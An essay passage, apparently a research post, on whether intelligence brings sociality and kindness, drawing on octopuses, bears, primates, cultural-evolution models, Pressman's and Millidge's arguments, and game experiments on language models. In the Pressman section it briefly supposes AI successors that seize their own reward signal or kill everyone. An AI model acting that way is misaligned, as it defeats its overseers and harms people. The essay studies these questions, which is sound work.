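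Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer gave a realist reply in 2012. They accept that evolution explains much of ordinary morality, such as special concern for one's own children, but argue that it does not easily explain the principle that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's, since acting on that principle would help strangers while leaving relatives worse off. They think we found the principle by reasoning. In their view, our ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but we then used it to reach conclusions that were of no use to our genes, as we did in higher mathematics.

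If they are right, an intelligent being could come to care about strangers without ever having lived in a group. This is the most direct route from intelligence to concern for others, but we can't test it on octopuses or bears, because no animal studied so far reflects on moral principles. One weakness is that the principle may not come from reason alone, since the only beings known to have reached it are social primates, who gain from appearing fair. Another is that a being might understand that others' good matters equally and still not be moved by it. The realist needs reason to motivate as well as inform, yet many people know what they ought to do and don't do it.

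### Is niceness natural?

Nate Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that kindness depends on details of human history that an AI would be unlikely to share. He is responding to the idea that a mind trained among other minds might come to value kindness because kindness is useful. Some evidence supports that idea. People are good at detecting those who only pretend to care, and psychopaths have not taken over the population.

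But caring is only one way to earn trust. A mind could also build a record of honesty or let its partners inspect its reasoning. Even a mind that adopted some of its partners' goals could differ greatly in the details, such as how long its patience lasts and which kinds of cheating it notices. Soares also suggests that human empathy relies on a shortcut. Other people's brains resemble ours, so we can use our own to model them, and imagining their pain hurts a little. An AI whose mind is unlike ours may not have that shortcut.

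Finally, a mind that reflects on its own conflicts might discard its kindness. Soares imagines an AI that is kind to people it can see but not to distant ones, and that resolves the inconsistency by giving up kindness. Reflection could equally lead it to extend its kindness to distant people, as Darwin expected humans to do, and a mind that already values others would have a reason to avoid changes that would make it stop valuing them. Soares's arguments are therefore strong objections to the view that kindness is inevitable, but they don't show how often it would develop.

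Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to aliens in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Aliens related to one another as ants are might cooperate very well without needing any general sense of friendship or reciprocity. Science fiction often portrays cooperative aliens with no empathy for humans as giant insects, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is partly justified. Other aliens might have instincts tuned to exact degrees of kinship. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about beings like us, though they think such concern is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI.

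The insect example is reasonable speculation, but close kinship doesn't always make animals less generous. Marmosets and tamarins live mostly with relatives and are among the most generous primates tested. According to Burkart and colleagues, an unrelated animal that joins a group of cooperative breeders often behaves just like the related helpers. Animals that evolved to help relatives usually recognize them by rough cues, such as a shared upbringing or, in ants, the colony's smell, so they sometimes help non-relatives too.

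One commenter objected to the title of Soares's essay, arguing that kindness is natural because it appears often and reliably in nature, and that "contingent" would be a better word. A trait can depend on special conditions and still recur wherever those conditions do. If marmosets, magpies and humans all became generous after they began sharing the care of their young, kindness is convergent in the biologist's sense. But shared care, rather than intelligence, would have produced it. Nearly all the animals in these tests were also helping companions they already lived with.

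## Could a solitary species ever reach human-level intelligence?

No solitary species has developed language, science or technology. A believer in the convergence claim can therefore accept that octopuses and bears are clever, but answer that the claim holds only above a threshold of intelligence that no solitary species can reach. This threshold reply is the best answer to the animal evidence, because there is a plausible explanation of what holds solitary animals back.

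### What one lifetime can teach

Peter Godfrey-Smith, who helped film the octopuses in Jervis Bay, explains in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that a young octopus never spends time with its parents, so it has only its genes and its own experience to go on. Humans learn most of their skills by watching, imitating and being taught. Godfrey-Smith follows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks that our ancestors crossed a "Rubicon" when they came to know more about living in their surroundings than anyone could have learned alone, and that they depended on one another's knowledge from then on. For example, many well-equipped European explorers in Australia died or turned back when they had no help from Indigenous people.

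The explorers show that intelligence and good equipment can't quickly replace local knowledge. But they had much less than a lifetime to learn, so they are weaker evidence about what a clever animal could learn alone in the place where it was born.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, apply the same idea to invention, comparing a society to a brain and its members to neurons. New techniques come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, and they spread because people copy what seems to work, often without understanding why. Invention goes faster when more people are in contact, copy more accurately and differ more in what they do. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". That may be true of people,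 who are all fairly smart, but living in groups is not enough for invention, since wildebeest live in large herds and invent nothing.

A simple calculation shows why accurate copying matters so much. Suppose each animal learns a fraction *f* of what the previous generation knew, and then makes one lifetime's worth of discoveries itself. Knowledge stops growing when these discoveries only just replace what copying loses:

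> *K* = *fK* + 1, so *K* = 1/(1 − *f*)

| Share of knowledge copied | Knowledge in the long run, in lifetimes of discovery |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 85% | 6.7 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

An octopus is close to the top row. If it became twice as good at learning alone, it would know twice as much, whereas a species that copied 99 per cent would know a hundred times as much without getting any better at learning alone. The formula ignores the limits of memory and assumes that discoveries never get harder, so it shows only how strongly the result depends on copying.

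The number of adults a youngster can watch also matters. If one adult in twenty has found a better way to open nuts, a youngster that can watch only its mother has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, while one that can watch thirty adults has a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰). Learning this way takes time, so animals that depend on it need long childhoods, during which somebody has to feed and protect them.

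### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans differ from other apes mainly in early skills for learning from others and communicating with them. The alternative is that humans are better at thinking in general. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared these ideas in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half.

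The physical tests involved tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing tools. Children and chimpanzees got about 68 per cent right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. The social tests involved copying a solution, following a person's gaze or gestures, and working out what somebody was trying to do. Children got about 74 per cent of these right, while both kinds of ape got between 33 and 36 per cent.

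This supports the view that humans have a special gift for learning from others, which appears before school could have produced it. Humans may still have an advantage in general intelligence, since the children matched much older chimpanzees, whose average age was ten. The social tests may also have favoured the children, who had been using language for about a year and were dealing with an adult of their own species.

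Orangutans live mostly alone in the wild, yet they did no worse than chimpanzees on the social tests. Ordinary group life therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce whatever separates humans from other apes.

Herrmann and colleagues think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. If they are right, human-level intelligence is partly a product of societies. A solitary species might evolve the ability to learn as well as a human child, but its members would have nobody to learn from.

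### When knowledge starts to build up

In the model behind the asocial brain hypothesis, knowledge can also build up over generations. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated 50 groups that began with ten individuals each and evolved for 200,000 generations. Each individual learned alone or copied its parent. It might then have a second round of learning, in which it could copy the more knowledgeable members of its parent's generation.

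The researchers counted culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain, learning alone, had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of acquiring as much knowledge as the average group member had. Populations reached this threshold only under a narrow range of conditions.

Accurate copying mattered most. When every individual started out as a copier, large brains and heavy reliance on copying evolved under many conditions, as long as copying was more than about 85 per cent accurate. In the more realistic case where every individual started out learning alone, the accuracy had to be close to 100 per cent. The true requirement may be lower, because the researchers deliberately made it hard for copying to evolve.

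The ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone, because poor learners left little worth copying and copying did not spread easily among those who learned too well alone. Knowledge had to be useful enough in their habitat to offset the demands of large brains. Finally, knowledgeable individuals had to have only slightly more offspring than others. If they had far more, populations quickly evolved large brains for learning alone, lost the variation that copying needed to spread, and often died out.

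Octopuses may already meet two of these conditions, since they learn well alone and many live in rich habitats. But they have almost no opportunity to copy their elders, and starting to copy would bring little benefit at first. In the simulation, copying was a disadvantage when nobody knew much, and lone learners soon took over even in populations that started with only copiers. A solitary species could therefore remain solitary even if it would eventually do much better by learning from others.

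The simulation doesn't prove that animals learning alone can never reach a human level of knowledge. Under the researchers' definition, knowledge that individuals can gain alone is never cumulative, however much of it they have. Lone learners in the simulation are limited by the burden of a large brain, which rises with the square of its size. That is a reasonable assumption, but an animal with more efficient brain tissue or better food could get further alone. The simulated lone learners also lived in groups, so the model includes no truly solitary species.

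In a separate simulation, described in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, culture and brain size could also drive each other upwards in a social species. This was more likely when the animals invented some behaviours that helped their group and some "Machiavellian" ones that helped only themselves. So even if culture needs a society, it may grow fastest in one where animals sometimes cooperate and sometimes act selfishly.

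### Who could build a radio telescope?

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum applies similar reasoning to life on other planets. He argues that to build something as complicated as a radio telescope, a species has to share a very large number of ideas among many individuals. A system flexible enough for that would count as language. He also thinks our ancestors' curiosity and language evolved because they were useful in social life, long before anybody used them for science. Aliens that built telescopes would probably have a similar past, and might well sing, dance and tell stories.

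Kershenbaum supports this by comparison with flight, which evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. All four use wings because there are few other ways to fly. Four separate origins are good evidence that flying animals need wings, but only one species is known to have built telescopes. His argument about language therefore depends on how hard it is to imagine an alternative.

It is still a good argument, because a telescope requires far more kinds of expertise than one animal could easily master. But it shows only that the builders must communicate, which doesn't mean they must like one another. Kershenbaum also accepts that alien societies might be very different from ours. Much cooperation on Earth depends on kinship, and nobody knows what aliens would have instead of genes or how they would be related to one another.

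The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, on Overcoming Bias. He finds it fairly plausible that a species needs sociality and language to reach human-level technology. But he argues that any aliens we meet will probably have had advanced technology for millions of years and used it to redesign themselves, so their evolutionary past would be a poor guide to what they are like now. Kershenbaum replied that they didn't disagree much, and that his book discusses what comes after biological evolution in only one chapter.

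In that book, as Hanson quotes it, Kershenbaum writes that he has "more faith" that a superintelligent being would be less inclined to destroy and dominate out of fear. This comes close to the convergence claim, but his argument about telescopes doesn't support it. Beings that no longer fear anyone might also have less reason to cooperate. He also writes that large-scale cooperation and innovation may require violence, which gives outsiders little reason to feel safe.

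### Coulson's underwater cities

In 2024 another zoologist, Tim Coulson, took nearly the opposite view. He suggests in *Professor Tim Coulson on Evolution and Human Extinction* that octopuses could become the next builders of a civilisation if humans and other apes died out. Octopuses solve problems, handle objects skilfully and live in many habitats. Crows and parrots are clever too, but Coulson thinks they lack the fine control of objects that building requires. He treats primates' dependence on their social networks as a weakness, because it might make it harder for them to adapt after a catastrophe. He says that over hundreds of thousands or millions of years, octopuses might build underwater communities that resemble cities, and perhaps eventually hunt on land.

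Coulson stresses that this is speculation, and nobody can rule out what a lineage might become in millions of years. But he doesn't explain how one octopus's discoveries would reach the next generation. Even the longest-lived cephalopods live only about five or six years, according to a letter in Inference (2021) by researchers working on the model and the cephalopod data. These are deep-sea species, and cephalopods in deeper water tend to have smaller brains, so the longest-lived species don't seem to be the ones with the largest brains.

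Living in water is another obstacle. Godfrey-Smith thinks metalworking probably depends on resources and high temperatures available only on land. He also lists three features that seem to matter for technology: a body that can manipulate things, the ability to do something new, and a centralised nervous system. Octopuses have the first two. Fish have a centralised nervous system but can manipulate very little. Crabs and other arthropods can manipulate things, but mostly in fixed ways. All three features came together in land vertebrates.

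These objections make Coulson's cities unlikely, but they also weaken the threshold reply. If octopuses lack technology because they live in water, die young and have decentralised nervous systems, then we can't tell how much their solitary lives contribute. Dolphins live long in complex societies and can learn by imitation, but they haven't built anything either. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is partly because dolphins' bodies are poorly suited to making things.

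### What one success can prove

Humans are the only species with advanced technology, so it is hard to tell which of our traits were necessary for it. We are social, but we also have hands, walk upright, live on land and cook our food.

A single case adds little evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Of the seven separate clever lineages counted earlier, five are social (apes, elephants, toothed whales, parrots and crows) and two are solitary (octopuses and bears). If only social species can develop technology, the one that did so had to be social. But if social life made no difference and each lineage was equally likely to get there first, it would still have been social five times in seven, or about 71 per cent of the time. The human case therefore favours the threshold view by only about 1.4 to one. Most of the support for that view has to come from the explanation of how knowledge builds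 up, not from the number of solitary species that have failed.

Nearly all social species have also failed to reach human-level intelligence. Parrots, elephants and chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions of years without developing science, so even if a society is necessary, it is far from sufficient.

James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that our intelligence, our compassion and our huge cooperative groups are parts of a single transition. He says complex reasoning and learning across generations require cooperation on a scale that neither small mammal groups nor insect colonies can provide. Because only one species in more than a billion has made this transition, he concludes that an AI developed by methods resembling biology is a billion times more likely to lack compassion than to have it.

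That figure doesn't follow, because nearly all of the billion species also lack human-level intelligence, so they aren't evidence of how often a mind that has it is compassionate. The only species known to have reached that level is compassionate, but one case is too few to support either Miles's fear or a hopeful version of the convergence claim. Miles also ignores the evidence that rats and marmosets help others when he describes all other animals as living in a world without compassion.

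### Using teachers without caring about them

An animal that has to learn from others could still value them only as sources of information, as an octopus may value a goatfish only as a way to find food. In the simulation, individuals copy whoever knows most, and the model doesn't represent whether they care about those they copy. Bumblebees learned to open a two-step box by foraging beside trained bees, presumably without needing to be fond of them.

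Miles mentions Immanuel Kant's remark that even a race of devils could build a state if they were intelligent enough. Such devils could also run schools, perhaps teaching for payment, publishing discoveries to win fame, and keeping their promises because nobody would teach a cheat. Miles doubts this would work for evolved beings, because they would have to be perfectly rational about the long term, and evolution doesn't produce perfection. This doubt is reasonable because if real concern makes parents more dependable, as Sober and Wilson argued, it might do the same for teachers.

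A better argument links cumulative culture to care. Muthukrishna and Henrich list tolerance and prosociality among the things that make copying more accurate, since a youngster can't learn much from an adult that chases it away. In the simulation, cumulative culture was most likely when breeding success was spread fairly evenly, as it is when animals form pairs or raise young together. Shared care of young was also the best predictor of generosity in primates. And a child that spends many years learning needs adults who will feed it throughout. So the conditions that help knowledge build up may also favour real concern for others.

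That makes some social values more likely in an evolved, technological species, but not certain, because fixed responses, trade or punishment could also keep adults feeding and teaching the young. Much of this evidence comes from primates, so it may reflect how our own relatives evolved more than what any species would need.

The argument gives even less reason to expect concern for outsiders. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that humans evolved a tendency to notice who belongs to which group because dealing with people who follow the same rules is useful. When groups compete, this tendency can lead people to favour their own group. Learning from outsiders can be very useful, but a group can copy its neighbours' boats and then use them to raid the neighbours' villages.

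### Giving an octopus fifty years

Suppose that octopuses lived for fifty years and survived long after breeding, but still avoided one another. Each would have much more time to learn and to use what it had learned. An old octopus might be an extraordinary hunter, but its knowledge would be lost when it died. Its descendants might evolve larger brains, since knowledge would be useful for longer, but each would still have to learn everything on its own.

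Suppose the young also grew up near adults. They could watch how an experienced octopus opened a clam or dealt with a shark, if the adult didn't eat them. Natural selection might then favour adults that tolerated their own young, and young that paid attention to adults. According to the letter in Inference, brains might even shrink at first, because an animal that can copy needs less brain to learn the same things.

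Overlapping generations would therefore give octopuses a reason to tolerate company, but not necessarily to enjoy it. A young octopus could watch a neighbour from a safe distance and leave once it had learned enough. If mothers began to feed their young for years, concern for the young would be more likely to evolve, for the reasons Churchland gives about mammals. Even then, mothers might care only for their own young, as mother bears do.

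Orangutans have long lives and long childhoods, but they have not developed cumulative culture on a human scale. Neither have chimpanzees, which have many potential teachers. Orangutans may have too few teachers, since they learn mainly from their mothers, but the comparison doesn't show that solitary living held them back.

Animals can also pass on useful things without meeting, as the octopuses of Jervis Bay do with their shell beds. Written records would let a solitary animal learn much more from animals that had died, but writing would be unlikely to evolve without language, and language is of little use to an animal with nobody to talk to.

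### The version of the claim that survives

The animal evidence is consistent with a limited claim. A lineage that reaches human-level technology through natural selection probably has to go through a long period when adults tolerate the young and the young learn from many others. Such a species would be social for at least part of its history and would have to cooperate well enough to preserve and share what it knew. It would probably also have some concern for its own young and companions, though the evidence for this is weaker.

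This is much weaker than the full convergence claim. It makes social life a condition for advanced intelligence rather than a result of it, and it gives no strong reason to expect kindness to outsiders.

The answer also depends on how a mind gets its knowledge. The letter in Inference describes three routes for animals: inheriting behaviour through genes, learning alone, and learning from others. Genes can store very complicated behaviour, such as how to build a spider's web, but they change too slowly to produce science. Learning alone is flexible, but each animal has to start again. Learning from others is therefore the only plausible route for an animal that has to acquire its knowledge within one life. But an artificial mind doesn't have to start with an empty memory or have a short life, and an AI trained on human writing can take in what many generations discovered without ever belonging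 to a society.

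## What do these animals tell us about whether an AI successor would be social?

An AI can skip the social history that an evolved species probably needs, so anyone who expects an AI successor to be social needs a different reason. John David Pressman and Beren Millidge each offered one in 2025. Pressman thinks AIs that like fun will want to have it together. Millidge thinks competition among many AIs will lead them to cooperate and then to value cooperation.

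### Six traits and a coin flip

Pressman's *Varieties of doom* borrows Yudkowsky's description of a good future as one with conscious beings who care about each other and have fun. Pressman divides this into traits and estimates how likely AI successors are to have each.

| Trait | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% | Language models seem self-aware, though nobody knows whether they feel anything |
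| There are many of them | 90% | Hardly anyone plans to run one giant AI, and signals between stars are too slow for a single mind |
| They care about each other | 99% | If they want to have fun, they will want to have it together |
| They get bored | 90% | Predictive models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, so a working agent needs something to break the loop |
| They don't just seize control of their own reward signal | 80% | Agents that cheat on small tasks fail at big ones, so developers have to deal with the problem early |
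| They look for new things to learn | 90% | Successful agent designs so far do this |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.46, which Pressman calls basically a coin flip and then lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. Pressman gave a seventh trait, a sense of free will, 50 per cent, but left it out of the calculation because a future could be good without it.

The two social traits account for very little of the doubt, since the chance of both is 89 per cent (0.9 × 0.99). Pressman starts with a practical kind of caring. An AI would regret losing a colleague's future work, but backups would make that loss small. Human caring goes further, because people grieve even for someone they had long stopped expecting anything from. The essay argues that playing together requires enough concern for the other players to keep the game worth joining, but it doesn't show that AIs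 would grieve as people do.

Animals give some reason to doubt the 99 per cent chance of caring. The octopuses that kept blowing a pill bottle around their tank needed no playmate, and neither did the raccoons that went on opening a box after eating the marshmallow. Pressman even describes video games as a solitary activity that people will spend hours on. A player might also keep a game fair only because nobody would play otherwise. If the chance of caring were 50 per cent, the total would fall from 0.46 to 0.23.

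Pressman's confidence comes partly from the view that people learn most of their behaviour because it is useful, so we should expect other minds to learn it too unless we have a reason to think otherwise. One commenter objected that a useful behaviour can have by-products that depend on how a particular brain produces it. An AI might cooperate as well as people do, but by a different method that doesn't produce friendship.

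### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the estimates is correct only if the traits are independent, or if each estimate already takes the others into account. Pressman ties caring to fun but doesn't work out the other connections. Without them, the chance of getting all six traits could be anywhere from 29 to 80 per cent. The six chances of failure add up to 71 per cent, so the chance of getting every trait is 29 per cent if no two ever fail together. It is 80 per cent if the other traits fail only when the least likely one does.

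The problem is much worse for Pressman's estimate of the paperclip scenario. Multiplying the six chances of failure gives 4 in 10 million, but if the traits tend to fail together, the same figures are consistent with a chance as high as 1 per cent, which is 25,000 times higher. An AI's design could cause several traits to fail together. Pressman thinks that an AI relying mostly on searching through possible plans, rather than on a language model, is less likely to be conscious, and such an AI might lack several of the other traits too. Pressman does advise readers to take the numbers "seriously but not literally".

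Another objection is that a future could lose most of its value by losing a single trait, as Yudkowsky has argued. If we accept the six estimates and treat them as independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that the future has every trait, a 39 per cent chance that it lacks exactly one, and a 15 per cent chance that it lacks more. On Yudkowsky's view, the chance of a nearly worthless future is then 54 per cent. Pressman's figure of 4 in 10 million is only the chance that all six are missing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good a future that lacks one trait would be, which facts about animals cannot settle.

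The six traits also don't determine what an AI wants most. As another commenter pointed out, a group of self-aware AIs could cooperate, avoid repeating themselves and keep learning, all to make more paperclips.

The estimate also concerns only whether AIs would care about *each other*. Pressman values a future run by a recognisably humanlike successor at 70 per cent of one run by humans, even if the successor has killed everyone, which the essay calls an atrocity. Alexander's list includes a ban on taking over by force, but the calculation leaves it out.

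### From competition to cooperation

Millidge gave the other argument in a talk in San Diego on 3 December 2025. It assumes that many AIs compete and none dominates. A common worry is that this competition would remove every value that doesn't help an AI gain resources or make copies of itself. Millidge answers that human values also came out of fierce competition. People who form a group can defeat people who fight alone, but the group lasts only if it stops its members from cheating. On this account, affection and friendship evolved to build cooperation, and anger and envy evolved to protect it. Culture then turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. A society of AIs might develop similar values in a similar way.

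Millidge doesn't expect this to happen everywhere. It requires agents of roughly equal power that gain from working together, can communicate, and meet often enough to remember one another and form reputations. Cheating must also be possible, because many values exist to prevent it.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in research on cooperation, shows why repeated meetings matter. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single game, defecting always pays more. Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *δ* of another with the same partner, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. The expected totals are:

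> cooperating throughout: 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*)
>
> defecting from the start: 3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperation earns at least as much as defection if *δ* is 50 per cent or more. At 80 per cent, cooperation earns 10 points and defection earns 7, while at 40 per cent cooperation earns about 3.3 and defection about 3.7.

Millidge's last condition is that computing power is limited. On this view, a value such as "do not steal" is a shortcut for creatures that can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that could always work it out might still cooperate, perhaps for ever, but it wouldn't need the value to do so.

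### Octopuses, bears and ants under the same conditions

| Condition | Octopuses | Bears | Ants within a colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar power | Often not, since some eat smaller ones | Not between an adult male and a cub | Mostly, among workers |
| Gains from cooperating | Apparently few with other octopuses, but large with fish | Few, since adults forage alone | Very large |
| Repeated meetings and memory | Short lives, though neighbours meet often where dens are crowded | Long lives, but little time together as adults | Constant contact, but workers usually recognise a smell rather than an individual |
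| Limited computation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Octopuses and bears fail to meet most of these conditions, so Millidge's version of the convergence claim predicts that they will be solitary. They are strong evidence against the claim that intelligence alone makes an animal social, which Millidge doesn't make. Millidge didn't add the conditions to explain octopuses away, since the conditions come from game theory and the talk never mentions octopuses.

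Passing this test is only modest support for Millidge's view, however, because a biologist who had never thought about values would also predict that animals with little to gain from company will live alone. Pumas are slightly better evidence. They live alone, but if they do return favours by sharing kills, they cooperate where Millidge's conditions hold.

Octopuses hunt with fish, and these hunts are a test of whether cooperation leads to social values. Millidge thinks anger evolved to punish cheats, and an octopus may feel something like anger when it punches an unhelpful grouper. But it could also punch because it has learned that punching works. The hunts therefore support only the claim that cooperation arises when it benefits those involved.

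Ants cooperate more closely than any of these animals without needing reputations, because they rely on kinship and a shared smell instead. Millidge's conditions are therefore not the only way cooperation can arise, and an AI society could resemble an ant colony more than a human one.

Honeypot ants illustrate the condition about power. Their colonies confront evenly matched neighbours with few deaths but may destroy much weaker ones. People would be in the weaker colony's position if AIs became far more capable than them, so Millidge's argument gives them the least reason to expect cooperation when they most need it. Replying to a critic, Millidge accepted that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. Competition may even work against good values. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*,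 treats the possibility that good values have inherent disadvantages as the hardest version of the problem.

### Friends, habits and calculations

The most important reply to Millidge came from a commenter who distinguished cooperating with someone from valuing them. As a child, the commenter had learned to ask a parent for lifts. When the commenter grew older and the habit stopped being useful, it disappeared almost at once. People drop thousands of habits this way, and doing so takes no special intelligence. If AIs learn to cooperate because it benefits them, they can also stop cooperating when it no longer does.

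On this view, it hardly matters whether an AI cooperates out of habit or after calculating the benefits. The calculating AI would betray its allies as soon as betrayal benefited it more, and the habitual one would do the same a little later, once it noticed this. The commenter thinks neither would be a real friend, because friendship needs something like an innate drive, which makes a person want a friend's company for its own sake. The argument also weakens Millidge's condition about computing power, because an AI wouldn't need enormous resources to notice that a rule had stopped being useful.

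Another commenter defended Millidge with the example of someone who grows up in a religious town and moves to a big city. Quoting the Bible may no longer win approval there, so that habit fades, but being nice to people still works, and the person may even become nice to more kinds of people. This is a fair point about cities, but it doesn't address the case that worries the critic, in which being nice no longer brings any benefit.

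The distinction fits the animal evidence well. A mother's love is a lasting drive that evolution cannot switch off when it stops serving her genes. By contrast, an octopus that follows goatfish only for food will leave them when they stop finding it. To apply this distinction to AI, we need to know whether training is more like evolution or learning a habit.

### What an AI has that an octopus lacks

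Training an AI model has something in common with both evolution and learning a habit. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and developers often leave them unchanged while people use the model. A tendency to cooperate could therefore outlast its usefulness, as an evolved drive can. But the model can also reason about a new situation and change its plan within minutes, much as people abandon a habit.

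Another difference makes AIs more likely than octopuses to be social. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of friendships, promises and grief, so it can absorb ideas about caring for others without growing up in a group. Millidge thinks this makes alignment easier, because the values we most want AIs to have are the ones people have put into words. However, a model can learn what kindness is without being disposed to act kindly.

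Copies of a model also exist alongside one another from the start. Millidge expects AIs to share thoughts directly instead of putting them into words, to remember past behaviour for longer than people do, and to inspect one another for signs of deceit. All of this would make cooperation easier for them than it is for any animal.

Some of the same abilities could make social values unnecessary. If AIs could read each other's minds well enough to rule out cheating, they would have less need for the values that protect against it. Two AIs with different goals might merge into one that pursues both, which would leave no partner to value. If one AI wanted only paperclips and another only staplers, they would have less to trade than two people with many interests.

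Copies of an AI raise the same difficulty as the ant colony. If a million copies with the same goal count as one individual, we can't infer from their teamwork how they would treat anyone else.

AIs also lack the history of parental care that seems to have produced concern for others in mammals, and they may lack the shortcut to empathy that Soares describes. So octopuses are a poor guide to whether an AI would be social. An AI has far more contact with human ideas than any octopus, but we have no more reason to expect it to have inherited a mammal's feelings.

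### Does reasoning make a model less cooperative?

Researchers can at least test how existing models behave. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game with four players. Each player chose whether to keep some points or put them into a shared pot, which the game doubled and divided equally. Each point put in returned two points to the group but only half a point to the player who gave it, so the group earned the most if everyone gave, even though each player could earn more by keeping everything.

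In 100 single-round trials by Li and Shirado, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 96 times, while its reasoning model o1 gave only 20 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 100 times, and its reasoning version gave twice. The drop was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave 99 times without reasoning and 93 times with it. In ten-round games, groups made up entirely of GPT-4o finished with an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of o1.

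These results count against the hope that intelligence alone makes a mind more cooperative, but they don't show that reasoning reveals a model to be selfish underneath. Developers train reasoning models differently, so something other than reasoning may explain the gap between o1 and GPT-4o. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, and giving fell to 33 per cent. But in at least one trial, the final step was to "ensure self-interest", which made a selfish answer more likely.

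Those models are now old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them newer, on four games including the prisoner's dilemma. The newer models nearly always defected in one-off games, while GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected even with reasoning turned off, so reasoning at the moment of choice can't be the only cause of defection. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which is an obvious cause.

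They then changed the games in ways that closely resemble Millidge's conditions. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the payoff after simulated competition, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
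| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners whose past choices are visible | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not calculated |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who asks | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

This is good evidence for the first half of Millidge's argument. Competition made single games slightly worse, but under the right conditions it produced almost complete cooperation. It doesn't support the second half, because the models mostly justified cooperating by their own payoff, and the critic expects AIs to drop that kind of cooperation when it no longer benefits them.

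Memory's effect on cooperation is also less simple than Millidge suggests. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Models that could see no past rounds often defected, and a short history made most of them more cooperative. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew longer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, and 21 per cent when it could see 80.

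When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length, in which everybody had cooperated, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the record was not the main problem. A long memory seems to make old betrayals harder to ignore. Millidge thinks people often get away with cheating because others forget it, but forgetting may also help people forgive.

### Cooperating when it no longer pays

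A direct test of the critic's reply is to remove the benefit of cooperating and see whether a model still cooperates. Affonso (2026) did this in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, using games that the models knew would last ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, whereas people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round.

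Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. That is possible, but Claude's moves also roughly match those of a player that copies its partner's last move. Claude cooperated after 93 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves and after less than 5 per cent of their defections. A copying player would also keep cooperating with a friendly partner in the last round, because it doesn't look ahead. Affonso accepts that Claude may not reason ahead when making these choices.

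The differences between models are stronger evidence against the convergence claim. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. They were fairly similar at coordinating and thinking strategically, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Over several generations, cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8 to 57 per cent in Google's Flash models. Larger models sometimes cooperated more than smaller ones from the same company, but the company that trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. If intelligence reliably led to cooperation, the rates should have moved closer together as the models improved.

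A model can also go on cooperating when that helps nobody. In an experiment by Huynh, Pham and colleagues (*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, 2026), six players each started with 40 units and could contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool reached 120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost everything with a probability that the researchers varied. The game never returned contributions, so they were wasted when the probability of loss was zero.

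Four of the five models paid anyway. Neutral wording made no difference, although most models paid less when told that only their own final payoff mattered. Several could correctly identify which choice had the higher expected payoff, but this hardly affected what they paid. So at least some habits in language models are harder to drop than the critic's childhood habit of asking for a lift. But these payments benefited no one, so a habit that persists when it is no longer useful is not necessarily concern for others.

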